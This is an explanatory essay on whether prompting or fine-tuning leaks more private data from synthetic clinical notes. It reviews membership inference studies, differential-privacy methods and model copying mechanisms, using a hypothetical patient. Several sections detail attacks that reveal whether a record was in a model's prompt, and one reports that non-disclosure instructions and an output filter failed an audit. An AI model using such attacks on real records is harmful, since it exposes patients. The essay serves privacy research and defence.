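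Some revealing facts don't fall into any category that a detector looks for. Zhao later tested this with researchers at OpenAI in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026). They took 5,000 simulated patient records and added 100 more, each with a made-up medicine that no other patient took. They used Privacy Filter to remove names, addresses and similar details from all the records, then fine-tuned models on the result. The models memorised the medicines about as well as models trained on the untouched records. This tested fine-tuning, but a block list made with the same software would have the same gap, and a prompted model could still copy the medicine.

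Zhao and colleagues had more success when they prompted a model to rewrite each record and replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient. In their example, a plain paraphrase kept the patient's name and the made-up medicine, while the rewrite with this instruction changed both, along with the address and date of birth. Models fine-tuned on such rewrites memorised far less about the medicines. Prompting can therefore help with facts that no block list covers, but the organisation then depends on the model's judgement of what is rare and has no list to check the result against.

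## The case that prompting exposes the people in the prompt more than fine-tuning would

A block list stops only the words on it. Even if a system never writes a word of Teresa Lindqvist's note, the note can change its answers in ways that reveal it was in the prompt. The opposite view, that prompting is riskier than fine-tuning for the people whose records are used, starts from this problem. A prompt holds so few records that each one has a large effect on every answer, whereas fine-tuning uses thousands, so each one has less effect.

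Prompting also needs far fewer records than fine-tuning to reach the same accuracy. In the first experiments to test this view, four film reviews in a prompt were enough to match the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on 5,536 reviews. If four records can match thousands, each must influence the answers far more, and membership inference works by detecting that influence. On this view, the people in a prompt are much easier to detect than they would be in a training set, even if a prompt exposes fewer people at a time and the clinic can delete it afterwards.

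### How confidence gives away an example

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, ran these experiments on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Their exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks at roughly the same accuracy, which few others have done.

Their systems sorted short texts into categories and output only a label. Suppose the clinic built such a system to route notes to departments, with four notes in the prompt, each followed by its correct department. An attacker who has Teresa's note submits it and checks the probability that the system gives to the correct department. This probability tends to be higher if her note is one of the four, because the prompt already contains the same words followed by the right answer. The attacker guesses that the notes with the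 highest probabilities were in the prompt.

For each task, Duan and colleagues tried 1,000 prompts with four examples each and kept the 50 most accurate ones that had no examples in common. They tested whether the attack could tell a prompt's four examples from the rest of the training data. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on as many records as it needed to reach a similar accuracy and ran the same attack on the fine-tuned model. The table gives the share of records used in the prompts or in fine-tuning that the attack identified at a strict and a loose cut-off.

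| Task | Records used for fine-tuning | Prompting, false-positive rate 0.1% | Fine-tuning, false-positive rate 0.1% | Prompting, false-positive rate 10% | Fine-tuning, false-positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (agnews) | 512 | 22.2% | 0.1% | 66.1% | 10.5% |
| Whether a text supports a statement (cb) | 16 | 27.2% | 5.1% | 63.2% | 32.5% |
| Film reviews (sst2) | 5,536 | 13.7% | 0.2% | 40.2% | 16.7% |
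| Types of question (trec) | 32 | 1.9% | 0.3% | 22.1% | 25.8% |

An attacker who guesses at random has a true-positive rate equal to the false-positive rate. Against the model fine-tuned on news stories, the attack was practically no better than guessing, yet it identified more than a fifth of the stories in the prompts at the strict cut-off. Fine-tuned models leaked most when they were trained on only 16 or 32 records, and on trec at the loose cut-off the fine-tuned model leaked more than the prompts did. Both results fit the idea that leakage depends on how many records share the influence on the model.

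The results varied widely between prompts. On news stories, the standard deviation at the strict cut-off was 21.2 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Large jumps are unavoidable because a prompt with four examples can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The averages vary less. If the 50 prompts are independent, the standard error for news stories is 21.2 ÷ √50, or about 3 points, which leaves a clear gap between prompting and fine-tuning. For trec, the standard error is about 1 point on an average of 1.9%, so the small difference at the strict cut-off could be chance.

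Even the result on news stories would not let an attacker pick the four examples out of a large collection. Among roughly 10,000 unused stories, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms, compared with an average of 0.9 correct hits. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker has one person in mind and already has reason to suspect that her record was used. If the attacker starts with even odds that it was, a flag at this cut-off raises them to about 222 to 1.

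The comparison is less even than it looks. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of GPT-2 and an added classifier, which leaves less room for memorisation than training all the weights. On film reviews, the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the best prompts even with the full training set, so they compared it with weaker prompts. But the 13.7% in their comparison is also the figure they give for the attack on their original prompts, so it may not come from the weaker ones.

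The effect also appears in Babbage, a version of GPT-3. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Duan, Dziedzic and two of the same co-authors ran the confidence test on Babbage with one encyclopaedia entry in each prompt, and the average AUC was 0.84. They did not attack a fine-tuned model for comparison.

### Averaging over several prompts

If each example has too much influence, the obvious remedy is to spread the influence over more examples. Duan and colleagues did this by putting the same question in many prompts, each with four different examples, and averaging the resulting probabilities. Teresa's note might make the model's output very confident for one of 16 prompts, but the other 15 don't contain the note, and the attacker sees only the average. A variant counts the answer from each prompt as a vote and reports each category's share of the votes.

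With 16 prompts, the average AUC fell below 0.55 on every task. Averaging over all 50 prompts also raised accuracy from 73% to 82% on news stories and from 85% to 90% on film reviews. The defence takes more computation, because the model has to answer every question 16 times. To make each person harder to detect, the clinic also has to put 64 people's records into prompts instead of four. Duan and colleagues point out that the defence comes with no mathematical guarantee.

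Averaging is simple when the answer is one label from a short list. But if a model wrote a whole clinic note from each of 16 prompts, it would produce 16 different notes, with no obvious way to average them.

### Attacks that see only the answer

The confidence test needs the system's probabilities, which many commercial services do not show. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that hiding them does not prevent this kind of attack. One of their tests gives the model the opening words of a record and compares its continuation with the original, since a model that has the record in its prompt tends to continue in much the same way. Another measures how consistently the model gives the correct label when the attacker insists on a wrong one. A model with the correct answer in its prompt usually takes longer to switch, so the attacker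 can use this resistance in place of the missing probability.

Wen and colleagues measured success by the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. With one example in the prompt, the second test had an advantage of over 95% on two of three tasks against LLaMA, a Meta model with seven billion weights. Against GPT-3.5, a much stronger commercial model at the time, their best result on trec was still over 60%. Asking the model whether it had seen the text worked fairly well on LLaMA but hardly at all on GPT-3.5. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 resisted some of the tests better and others worse.

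Adding examples to the prompt made both main tests less successful, as the dilution argument predicts. An example's position also mattered. In GPT-3.5 prompts with six examples, one test had an advantage of 27.6% for the first example and 21.6% for the third. Wen and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models make less use of the middle of a long prompt. A clinic could put its most sensitive notes in the middle, though the model might then learn less from them. These tests show that prompted systems leak, but none involved fine-tuned models, so they don't show that prompting leaks more than fine-tuning.

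### When the question decides which record enters the prompt

If the clinic picks ten of its 40,000 notes at random for each answer, Teresa's note will appear in one prompt in 4,000, and an attacker who asks about her will almost always find nothing. But many systems instead search for the records most similar to the question, because similar examples produce better answers. Anyone who submits text similar to Teresa's note will then probably bring it into the prompt.

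Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, tested a system that answers questions about a passage it is given. The system finds the most similar passage in its collection and adds it to the prompt, along with that passage's own question and answer. The researchers ran each test twice, once with the target passage in the collection and once without it. Their attacks exploit the fact that a system can answer well from an incomplete passage if the complete one is already in its prompt. They used paraphrases of the targets, since a real attacker might not have the exact wording, but the search still usually found the original.

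The attacks reached an AUC of 0.89 on questions about news stories. At a false-positive rate of 1%, attacks with the full paraphrase identified 17% to 36% of the records that were in the collection, depending on the model and the attack. The models were small, and each prompt contained a single example, which is the easiest case for an attacker because no other record dilutes the signal. The attacks also need many queries for each record.

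Kulkarni and colleagues adapted prompt averaging to written answers. Their system retrieves several similar records, puts them into separate prompts, collects the most common words in the answers, and has the model compose a final answer from those words. In most cases this cut the attack's true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, by as much as a factor of five, even though the attacker now had the exact text. An attacker has no comparable way to make one chosen record more prominent in a fine-tuned model, because training ends before the first question arrives.

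### Copied digits in published tables

All the attacks so far need a live system, so the clinic could avoid them by publishing only a file. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker only the published output. They studied tables of mostly numerical data, which language models write as text, one digit or group of digits at a time.

Their method uses edit distance, the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. Suppose a row in the clinic's table gives a patient's age, blood pressure and virus count as "52 138 4170", and the synthetic table contains "53 140 4200" and "52 138 9170". By ordinary numerical distance, the first synthetic row is much closer, because all three values are nearly the same, while the virus count in the second is off by 5,000. But the first differs from the original in five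 characters and the second in only one. Such a close match is unlikely to occur by chance, so the second row suggests that the model copied the original and changed a digit. For each real row, the attacker finds the smallest edit distance to any synthetic row, then treats the real rows with the lowest values as the likely members.

Ward and colleagues prompted three models with 32, 64 or 128 rows from each of 35 public tables and had them write the same number of new rows. The first two models in the table below are general language models. TabPFN-v2 is a smaller model trained on tables, so its results are weaker evidence about language models. The fine-tuned models were trained on five tables, three of which were also among the 35.

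| Generator | AUC | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, prompted | 0.63 | 0.97 in its 20 worst runs |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.54 | 0.60 in its 20 worst runs |
| TabPFN-v2, given rows as examples | 0.58 | 0.97 in its 20 worst runs |
| Most fine-tuned language models | 0.50 to 0.59 | One result of 0.64, for Qwen 2.5-3B on diabetes data |
| RealTabFormer, fine-tuned | 0.59 to 0.70 | Average of 0.65 over the five tables |

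Some runs of the prompted models leaked much more than the averages suggest. In Llama's 20 worst runs, the attacker could identify 64% of the example rows with no false alarms. In several TabPFN-v2 runs, the attacker could perfectly separate used rows from unused ones. One of these runs used 128 rows of baseball statistics, and there the usual attacks based on numerical distance missed the leak.

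Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generally leaks less than prompting. An exception is RealTabFormer, a published method for fine-tuning GPT-2 on tables, which on average leaked slightly more than the worst prompted model. It has a safeguard against rows that come too close to the originals, but the safeguard measures numerical distance and so can miss copied digits. RealTabFormer also produced the most useful data of the fine-tuned generators, and some of the others may have scored low on leakage partly because they imitated the originals badly.

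The risk also depends on how much text the clinic publishes. When RealTabFormer generated ten times as many rows as it had trained on, the AUC was up to 20 percentage points higher than when it generated the same number, presumably because each extra row is another chance to reproduce something memorised. Ward and colleagues did not repeat this test with prompting, but a clinic that generates thousands of notes from the same ten examples gives the model many such chances.

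### The same number of rows on both sides

The prompted models in *When Tables Leak* saw at most 128 rows, while four of the five fine-tuning tables had about 2,000 to 46,000. The number of rows could therefore explain much of the difference in leakage. In the prompted runs, leakage was higher with fewer rows. Llama's AUC fell from 0.67 with 32 rows to 0.60 with 128, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.55 to 0.52. Qwen's high result also came from the smallest of the five fine-tuning tables.

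*Risk In Context* (Byun, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with two of the same authors, comes closer to an equal comparison. The researchers gave the same 32, 64 or 128 rows to the three prompted models and to three conventional generators trained from scratch on each table. They ran a range of attacks on every output and kept the best result. The average AUC was 0.667 for Llama, 0.620 for TabPFN-v2 and 0.587 for GPT-4o-mini, and between 0.580 and 0.627 for the trained generators, so only Llama was above their range. At a false-positive rate of 1%, attackers identified 18.1% of Llama's rows and at most 6.1% of those used by the trained generators.

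All the trained generators leaked more when they had fewer rows, just as the prompted models did. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because an AUC from only 32 rows varies a good deal by luck, and the best of many attacks will usually beat 0.5 even if nothing leaks. *When Tables Leak* avoids the bias from choosing the best attack because it uses only one. Neither study fine-tuned a language model on the same few rows that it put in a prompt, which would be the most useful test of this view.

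Byun and colleagues also found that rows with rare values are the most exposed. On the four tables where Llama leaked most, the strongest attack had an AUC of 0.979 for these rows, compared with 0.814 for all rows. Processing the rows in batches of ten lowered these to 0.740 and 0.702, largely because the model stopped producing rare values. The relationships between columns also almost disappeared from the synthetic data. In the clinic's records, the rare values would belong to people like Ashby's only 52-year-old school bus driver.

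### Clinical notes that a model wrote from key phrases

Evidence on hospital notes is more limited. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, used GPT-3.5 to rewrite discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the same de-identified hospital collection that Ramesh and colleagues used. Software extracted up to 1,000 key phrases from each real summary, and the model wrote a new description of a patient using those phrases in their original order. The prompts contained no example notes. This method is closer to paraphrase than to in-context learning, and each synthetic note draws on a single patient.

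Sarkar and colleagues then trained a classifier on the synthetic notes to assign diagnosis codes. They tested whether an attacker who had a patient's real note could tell from the classifier's probabilities that it was among the sources of the synthetic notes. The attacker's advantage was 32% to 35%, compared with 37% when they trained the classifier on the real notes. The synthetic notes were also almost as useful as the real ones. Reducing the number of key phrases from 1,000 to 250 had little effect on the notes' usefulness or the attacker's advantage.

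The signal passed from the real notes to the synthetic ones and then to the classifier, even though the real notes contained no names. A clinic that removed every name from its prompts could therefore still reveal whose notes it had used. But there were 4,033 source notes, so the result does not depend on a few examples dominating a prompt. Sarkar and colleagues also did not test a fine-tuned generator. Their test favoured the attacker, who learned to recognise members from other notes whose membership status was already known.

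### The reply: a detected record is not a disclosed one

Supporters of prompting can answer that most of this evidence concerns a different danger. Duan and colleagues attacked systems that return a single label. Wen and colleagues and Kulkarni and colleagues also had to query a live system, often many times, which is impossible once the clinic has published a file and shut the system down. The attacker in these tests already has the record or a close paraphrase of it. A stranger who reads the clinic's synthetic notes does not, and would learn something about Teresa only if the notes contained it.

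None of these researchers counted names in synthetic text, so a high AUC is compatible with the 2024 hospital test, in which prompting repeated fewer of the words around identifiers than fine-tuning did. Small changes in a model's confidence can reveal that it was given a note, even when a reader could not connect anything it writes with a patient.

This reply is weaker against the results on tables, where the attacker had only the published file and the signal came from copied content. Ward and colleagues found that RealTabFormer leaked more as they lengthened the digit strings in artificial data. In real records, long digit strings are often account numbers, phone numbers or dates. The researchers acknowledge that edit distance works less well on free text, because a model can express the same fact in many ways. Edit distance would detect a phone number copied into a synthetic clinic note,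 but might miss a paraphrase of Teresa's diagnosis.

Revealing that someone's note was in the prompt can also harm them. An insurer or a former husband may well have a copy of Teresa's note. If all the examples came from the addiction programme, anyone who found out that her note was among them would learn that she was in the programme, even if her name were blocked in the output.

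## The case that neither method is safe without a proven limit on what one record can change

A leakage test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. The usual attacks missed the copied digits that Ward and colleagues found in synthetic baseball statistics, so a clinic that ran only those attacks on a table with the same kind of leak would have judged it safe and published it.

Test results also tend to be averages, which can hide the higher risk to people with unusual details, as in the tables that Byun and colleagues tested. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextLeak* that tests on ordinary or randomly chosen examples can systematically underestimate the danger, because one unusual record may leak where the others do not. Teresa Lindqvist, the only school bus driver of her age in Ashby, could therefore be at higher risk than a low average suggests.

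On this view, the choice between prompting and fine-tuning matters less than whether the clinic uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the output. The limit holds for every record, however unusual, and against attacks that nobody has invented yet, whatever people later do with the output. Both methods can provide this guarantee, but in different ways and with different trade-offs.

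### Limiting each note's pull during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally reaches the guarantee through DP-SGD. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) sets out what happens at each training step:

1. The software takes a small batch of notes and computes a gradient for each one separately. A gradient is the set of changes to the weights that would make that note more probable.
2. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that exceed a fixed maximum, C.
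3. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and changes the weights accordingly.

Suppose C is 1, a routine note has a gradient of length 2, and Teresa's note has a gradient of length 12 because the model predicts it poorly. The second step shortens both gradients to length 1, so her note no longer has a larger effect than the routine one. If 500 notes in the batch make "was discharged home" more likely, their combined effect is much larger than the noise. Only one note makes "Lindqvist" more likely, and noise of about the same size hides its effect.

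This is why DP-SGD works best with a lot of data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that it generally needs large datasets and large batches. Each private model in that study took about 24 hours to fine-tune on one data-centre graphics card. Every training step uses up part of the total ε. Once training ends, though, the clinic can generate as many notes as it likes without further weakening anyone's privacy.

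### A vote among groups of notes

Prompting has no training step, so the clinic has to add noise while the model writes. It divides its notes into non-overlapping groups and runs the model once per group. It then combines the predictions for the next word with some randomness and releases only the result. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that this protects the text but not the model, which is enough if the clinic publishes only text.

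Suppose 20 groups each vote for the word that should begin the next sentence, choosing from a list of 100 permitted words. The software then picks a word at random, giving each word a probability proportional to e^(ε × its votes / 2). This rule, called the exponential mechanism, satisfies differential privacy because one note can change only one group's vote. The table uses ε = 1.

| Next word | Votes with Teresa's note | Chance | Votes without it | Chance |
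|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 12 | 75.4% | 12 | 72.6% |
| She | 7 | 6.2% | 8 | 9.8% |
| Teresa | 1 | 0.31% | 0 | 0.18% |
| Each of the other 97 words | 0 | 0.19% | 0 | 0.18% |

In an ordinary prompt, Teresa's note might make her name almost certain to appear. Here it raises the chance from 0.18% to 0.31%, a factor of 1.7, which is within the limit of e¹, or about 2.7. Her name will almost never be chosen, and if it is, a reader can't tell whether her note or luck put it there.

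The vote works less well when the notes have little in common. After "Ms", each group might vote for its own patient's surname. If 20 surnames got one vote each, the software would choose almost at random from the whole list. *Data-adaptive Differentially Private Prompt Synthesis for In-Context Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) limits the damage by permitting only the words the model rates most probable without any private examples in its prompt, which would probably exclude a rare surname.

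They also add less noise where the groups agree. For example, nearly every group will predict "City" after "New York", regardless of which patients it includes. On five tasks, most of the groups' predictions were close enough that the noise could be 5 to 14 times smaller than in an earlier method. At ε = 1, a model that used the resulting synthetic examples sorted news stories with 65.4% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for the earlier method and 65.9% without privacy protection.

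### The price of every further word

In the example, ε = 1 covered a single word. If the clinic repeated the vote for each word of a 200-word note, simple addition would give ε = 200. Under tighter formulas, ε grows roughly with the square root of the length, but it is still large for long texts.

Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, use scores instead of votes. Their method puts each private record into its own prompt and has the model score every possible next token. It clips the scores to a fixed range, which limits each record's influence, and averages them. It then averages the result with the scores from a public prompt that names only the topic, and draws the next token at random. The method needs no separate noise because the random draw already supplies it, as *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for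 Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) explains for a similar method.

For one synthetic text, the guarantee is

ε = c √(2T ln(1/δ)) / (s τ),

where c is the clipping limit, T the maximum number of tokens, s the number of private records and τ the temperature, which makes the draw more random as it rises. With c = 10, T = 100, δ = 1 in 100,000 and τ = 2, the clinic would need about 240 real notes to write one synthetic note at ε = 1. To keep that guarantee, it would have to use 240 different notes for the next one. A collection of 40,000 notes would yield about 167 synthetic notes, each no longer than a paragraph.

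Bhusal and colleagues used their synthetic texts as examples in later prompts, which needs only a handful. At ε = 1, a small model given four of them classified news stories with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for four real stories and 24.8% for no examples. The synthetic examples did worse than real ones on two tasks that involved finding film genres and directors' names. The private records may not have contributed much to the good results. Accuracy on news was higher at ε = 1 than with no privacy limit (73.5%), so part of the benefit probably came from the public prompt. A test with examples written from the public prompt alone would settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

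The method did resist attack when Bhusal and colleagues tested it. They put emails into the prompts and told the model to extract the addresses, but it revealed no private addresses at ε = 1, 4 or 8. A membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.94 with real examples in the prompts and 0.52 with synthetic ones at ε = 4.

They expect private fine-tuning to produce better text and accept that it may suit large volumes better. *SynBench* (2025) is more pessimistic. It tried to copy a whole dataset with an earlier method that conserves the privacy budget by using predictions made without private examples whenever they are close enough to those made with them. None of the published settings produced coherent text. Lowering the temperature did, but then about 90% of the tokens had to come from the private prompts, and the privacy budget ran out before there was enough text to represent the dataset.

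### Short answers at a lower price

A system that returns one label pays for only one token. Romijnders and colleagues run the model once for each private example and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gives to each label. They limit how far one example can lower a label's score, then draw a label at random in favour of high scores. Ordinary voting throws information away, because a model that is 51% sure counts as much as one that is 99% sure. (As printed, their clipping rule gives the best possible score to the least likely labels. Other parts of the paper imply that these labels should get the lowest permitted score.)

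The difference is large when there are few examples. The table shows accuracy with eight examples at ε = 4.

| Task | No examples | Ordinary voting | Adding log-probabilities | Eight examples, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.4% | 65.5% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Encyclopaedia topics | 71.2% | 46.3% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Types of question | 68.4% | 52.4% | 78.9% | 80.5% |

With only eight votes, the noise hurt performance so much that on two tasks the model would have done better without any examples. The newer method scored at most 2.6 points below ordinary prompting. It did worse in a test with made-up names for images, where the model had no prior knowledge to use. With four examples and ε = 1, accuracy was 35%, compared with 89% without privacy. The guarantee also covers only one answer. At ε = 4 per answer, a hundred questions about the same eight patients would bring the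 total to 400 by simple addition.

*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) describes a method for longer answers. The model answers the same question from 100 groups of private examples and 100 groups of public ones. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, groups similar answers into clusters, and adds noise to the clusters' centres and sizes. For each of the largest clusters, it takes the answer nearest the noisy centre from those written with public examples, and the model chooses among these. Private records therefore influence which answer is chosen, but the model writes the published answer using only public examples.

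On patients' medical questions, GPT-4o rated the private method's answers 2.82 out of 5 at ε = 1 and 3.11 at ε = 8. An ordinary prompt with four private examples scored 2.86, and one with only public examples scored 2.75. The private method's small gain over the public-only prompt may be overstated, because that prompt used examples from a different website, while the private method's public examples came from the same website as its private ones. Joo and colleagues warn that the risk accumulates with every question, and suggest replacing the private examples once a set number of questions has used up the privacy budget.

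### A guarantee on one step out of several

A method can include differential privacy without protecting the whole record. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* starts with real posts, called seeds, and removes obvious identifiers. A model writes five condensed versions of each post. The software scores how close each version is to the original, adds noise to the scores and keeps the version with the highest noisy score. Another model expands that version into a new post, and filters remove new posts that are too similar to the originals.

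The proof covers only the choice among the five versions. The versions come straight from the private post, so if all five mention a bus driver on HIV medication, the noisy choice cannot remove her. The proof also leaves out the similarity filter, which compares the new posts with the real ones again. Finally, the proof assumes an ε of at most 1, but two of the three private settings tested were 2 and 4.

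The results fit this reading. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8 on scores that run from 0 to 1, so the choice is practically random. Yet models trained on the synthetic posts predicted the next word about as well as models trained on posts made without noise. With text from GPT-2 and a smaller relative, accuracy was 34% to 36% in both cases. One printed example, made without noise, kept the twin sisters, the daughter with autism and the month of missed rent from the original post. Membership inference attacks mostly came close to guessing, so the method may well offer some protection in practice, but its ε does not limit what one person's post can change in the published text.

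### Checking a guarantee from outside

Proofs can rest on wrong assumptions, and programmers make mistakes when implementing them, so Choi and colleagues audit private prompting methods by experiment. They prepare a set of private examples and, in a random half of the runs, replace one with a canary. They then ask the system a question designed to reveal the canary's presence and guess from the output whether it was there. An accuracy of 50% means they detected nothing, and 100% means complete leakage.

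The guesses also give a minimum for the real ε. Suppose the auditor detects the canary in 40% of the runs that contain it and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Ignoring δ, the first rate can be at most e^ε times the second, so ε must be at least ln(0.4 / 0.1), or about 1.4. If the system's makers had promised ε = 1, they would be wrong, provided there were enough runs to rule out luck. An audit can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, since a better attack might find more leakage.

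Instructions not to disclose the examples did not help. Choi and colleagues tried two kinds of such instructions and a filter in which GPT-5 checked the answers for private information. The filter stopped ordinary attempts to extract the examples, but the audit still found complete leakage in all three models. The audit needed only a recognisable change in the answer, not private text that the filter could detect.

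They also audited two methods with differential privacy, one that adds noise to votes on a label and another that adds it to the average meaning of written answers. Leakage rose with ε in both, as the theory predicts, but levelled off below the theoretical limit. With a single group, the measured and theoretical values nearly matched. With more groups, there was some protection even without noise, because the other groups diluted the canary's effect. Duan and colleagues saw the same thing when they averaged over several prompts. The real risk to users was probably lower than measured, because the auditors could see the combined result before the system turned it into a final answer.

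Both methods were less useful than ordinary prompting, even with the noise switched off. The model never sees all the examples together, because they are split into groups. The method for written answers also returns only text that the model wrote without any private examples, so it can convey little of what they contain. Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods either leak completely or lose much of their usefulness. That conclusion may be too harsh for newer methods, because Romijnders and colleagues later improved on the label vote that Choi and colleagues audited.

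### What the limit costs

The main practical objection to differential privacy is the loss of quality. In the 2024 hospital test, it made the synthetic notes much less useful for training classifiers. The results were worse in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, where small models fine-tuned with DP-SGD on about 9,000 posts wrote mostly incoherent text at ε between 1 and 4. An organisation with a few hundred records may find neither method usable.

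The guarantee itself causes some of the loss. If no single record can noticeably change the output, readers cannot learn from it about a disease that only one patient has, even though rare diseases are one reason for wanting synthetic notes. Fifty patients with the same disease can together influence the output, but the noise obscures their influence more than that of 5,000 patients with high blood pressure. Romijnders and colleagues caution that, in earlier research, differential privacy sometimes reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups.

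The clinic can improve the text by raising ε, but at ε = 8 it would again rely mainly on tests. The prompting methods that still work at ε = 1 are more convincing here, although they produce only short answers or a few examples.

Bhusal and colleagues' method needs the model's scores for every possible token, which many commercial services do not provide. Joo and colleagues' method needs only the finished answers, but it runs the model about 200 times per question.

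### One record is not one person

Suppose Teresa has eight notes and the clinic spreads them over eight of the 20 groups in the earlier vote. If those eight groups all vote for "Teresa", while "The" keeps eight votes and "She" keeps four, her name has a 26% chance of winning, up from 0.18% without her notes. Her name may therefore appear even though the software meets its guarantee for each note.

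With prompting, the clinic can simply put all of Teresa's notes in the same group, which gives her one vote however often she visits. With fine-tuning, it can add up the gradients from all her notes and limit the size of the total. Either way, the clinic has to know whose notes are whose. To cover her brother's file as well, it would have to treat the family as one unit. That would leave fewer separate groups, so the signal would be weaker relative to the noise.

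The same value of ε can therefore mean different things. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* contrasts VaultGemma, which Google trained from the start with differential privacy, with the study's own fine-tuned models. VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, made by splitting and joining documents, so a long file about one person can count as several records. The fine-tuned models' guarantee covers whole documents, which suits a collection with one document per person. Romijnders and colleagues also point out that an earlier method for writing synthetic examples treats the labels as public. If the label is a diagnosis, the guarantee does not protect it, even though it may be what a patient most wants to hide.

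### Names that many records share

A common name can win the vote even if each person counts only once. If most of the notes mention Harrow Lane and 15 of the 20 groups vote for "Harrow", it will win about 94% of the time, and removing any one note would hardly change that. The name of a doctor who signs hundreds of notes can win in the same way. This helps explain why so many identifiers survived private fine-tuning in the 2024 hospital test.

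Supporters of guarantees can reply that the clinic should also remove identifiers first, because the two protections have different weaknesses. Detection software can miss uncommon names and rare facts, such as the made-up medicines in the test by Zhao and colleagues. Differential privacy protects these details best, because a rare surname or a medicine that only one patient takes would get a single vote. The combination still fails for a patient with 50 notes if the software misses their uncommon name and the clinic counts each note separately instead of counting the patient once.

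## When a model copies a name alone and when it copies the record with it

The case for prompting relies on the low count of copied contexts in the 2024 hospital test. If prompted models generally return patients' names without the facts about them, a stranger who finds Teresa Lindqvist's name in a synthetic note learns nothing true about her health. But that count comes from one model, one collection of notes and one kind of prompt. Other prompts have produced text that keeps names with the right facts, and research on how models copy text suggests why they can copy a name either with or without its context.

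### Two ways of copying

A language model contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one kind, the induction head. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the head makes B more probable when A appears again. For example, if a prompt contains "Teresa Lindqvist", a second "Teresa" makes "Lindqvist" likely to come next. By repeating this step at each token, the model can reproduce a whole passage.

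*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models depend on induction heads to learn made-up sequences from a prompt. With these heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. The study also notes that some words, such as "San" or "New", can have many different successors within one text. A hospital's name that occurs in ten notes can likewise have ten different successors, and the copying rule then favours each of them only weakly.

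In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second kind of head, which copies the meaning of a whole word instead of its tokens. When they switched off the token-copying heads in Meta's Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Switching off the meaning-copying heads instead made it worse at translation and synonyms, while it copied nonsense as well as before. Two of the three other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

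When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token-copying heads and told the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased instead, keeping nearly all the content but changing some words and the order of the phrases. A phone number has no meaning to paraphrase, so a model has to copy it token by token, but the model can repeat Teresa's job and diagnosis in other words.

### How a name stays attached to its facts

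A model needs more than copying to connect Teresa with her own medication when the prompt also describes nine other patients. Researchers call this connection binding. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Feng and Steinhardt first suggested in 2023 that models give the members of a group a shared internal tag. Researchers later proposed that the tag records the group's place in the list.

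Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that place is only part of the answer. They gave nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. They then replaced part of a model's internal state with the state from a different list and watched how the answer changed. This revealed three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism finds the second group in the list and takes the name from it.
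- The lexical mechanism finds the group that contains "pie".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to "Ann". Models need it because they read from left to right, so nothing about pie can be stored at "Ann", which comes first.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism worked well at both ends but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where it often pointed to a neighbouring group. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same weakness in a new test of Gemma-2-2B, one of the nine models. The other two mechanisms usually correct the error. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put long stretches of filler text between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. A prompt full of long clinical notes may therefore lead a model to attribute one patient's facts to another.

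Models can also update a binding. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identified a small group of heads in Gemma and Llama models that passes on new information when something changes and retrieves it when the model needs it. A model could use these heads to track which drug Teresa takes after her doctor changes it.

### Two notes and a new set of labels

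Suppose the clinic gives a model this prompt, which ends with labels for the note it wants:

> HIV; female. Teresa Lindqvist, 52, came to the Harrow Lane clinic on 14 March. She drives the school bus in Ashby. We changed her HIV medication because of dizziness.
>
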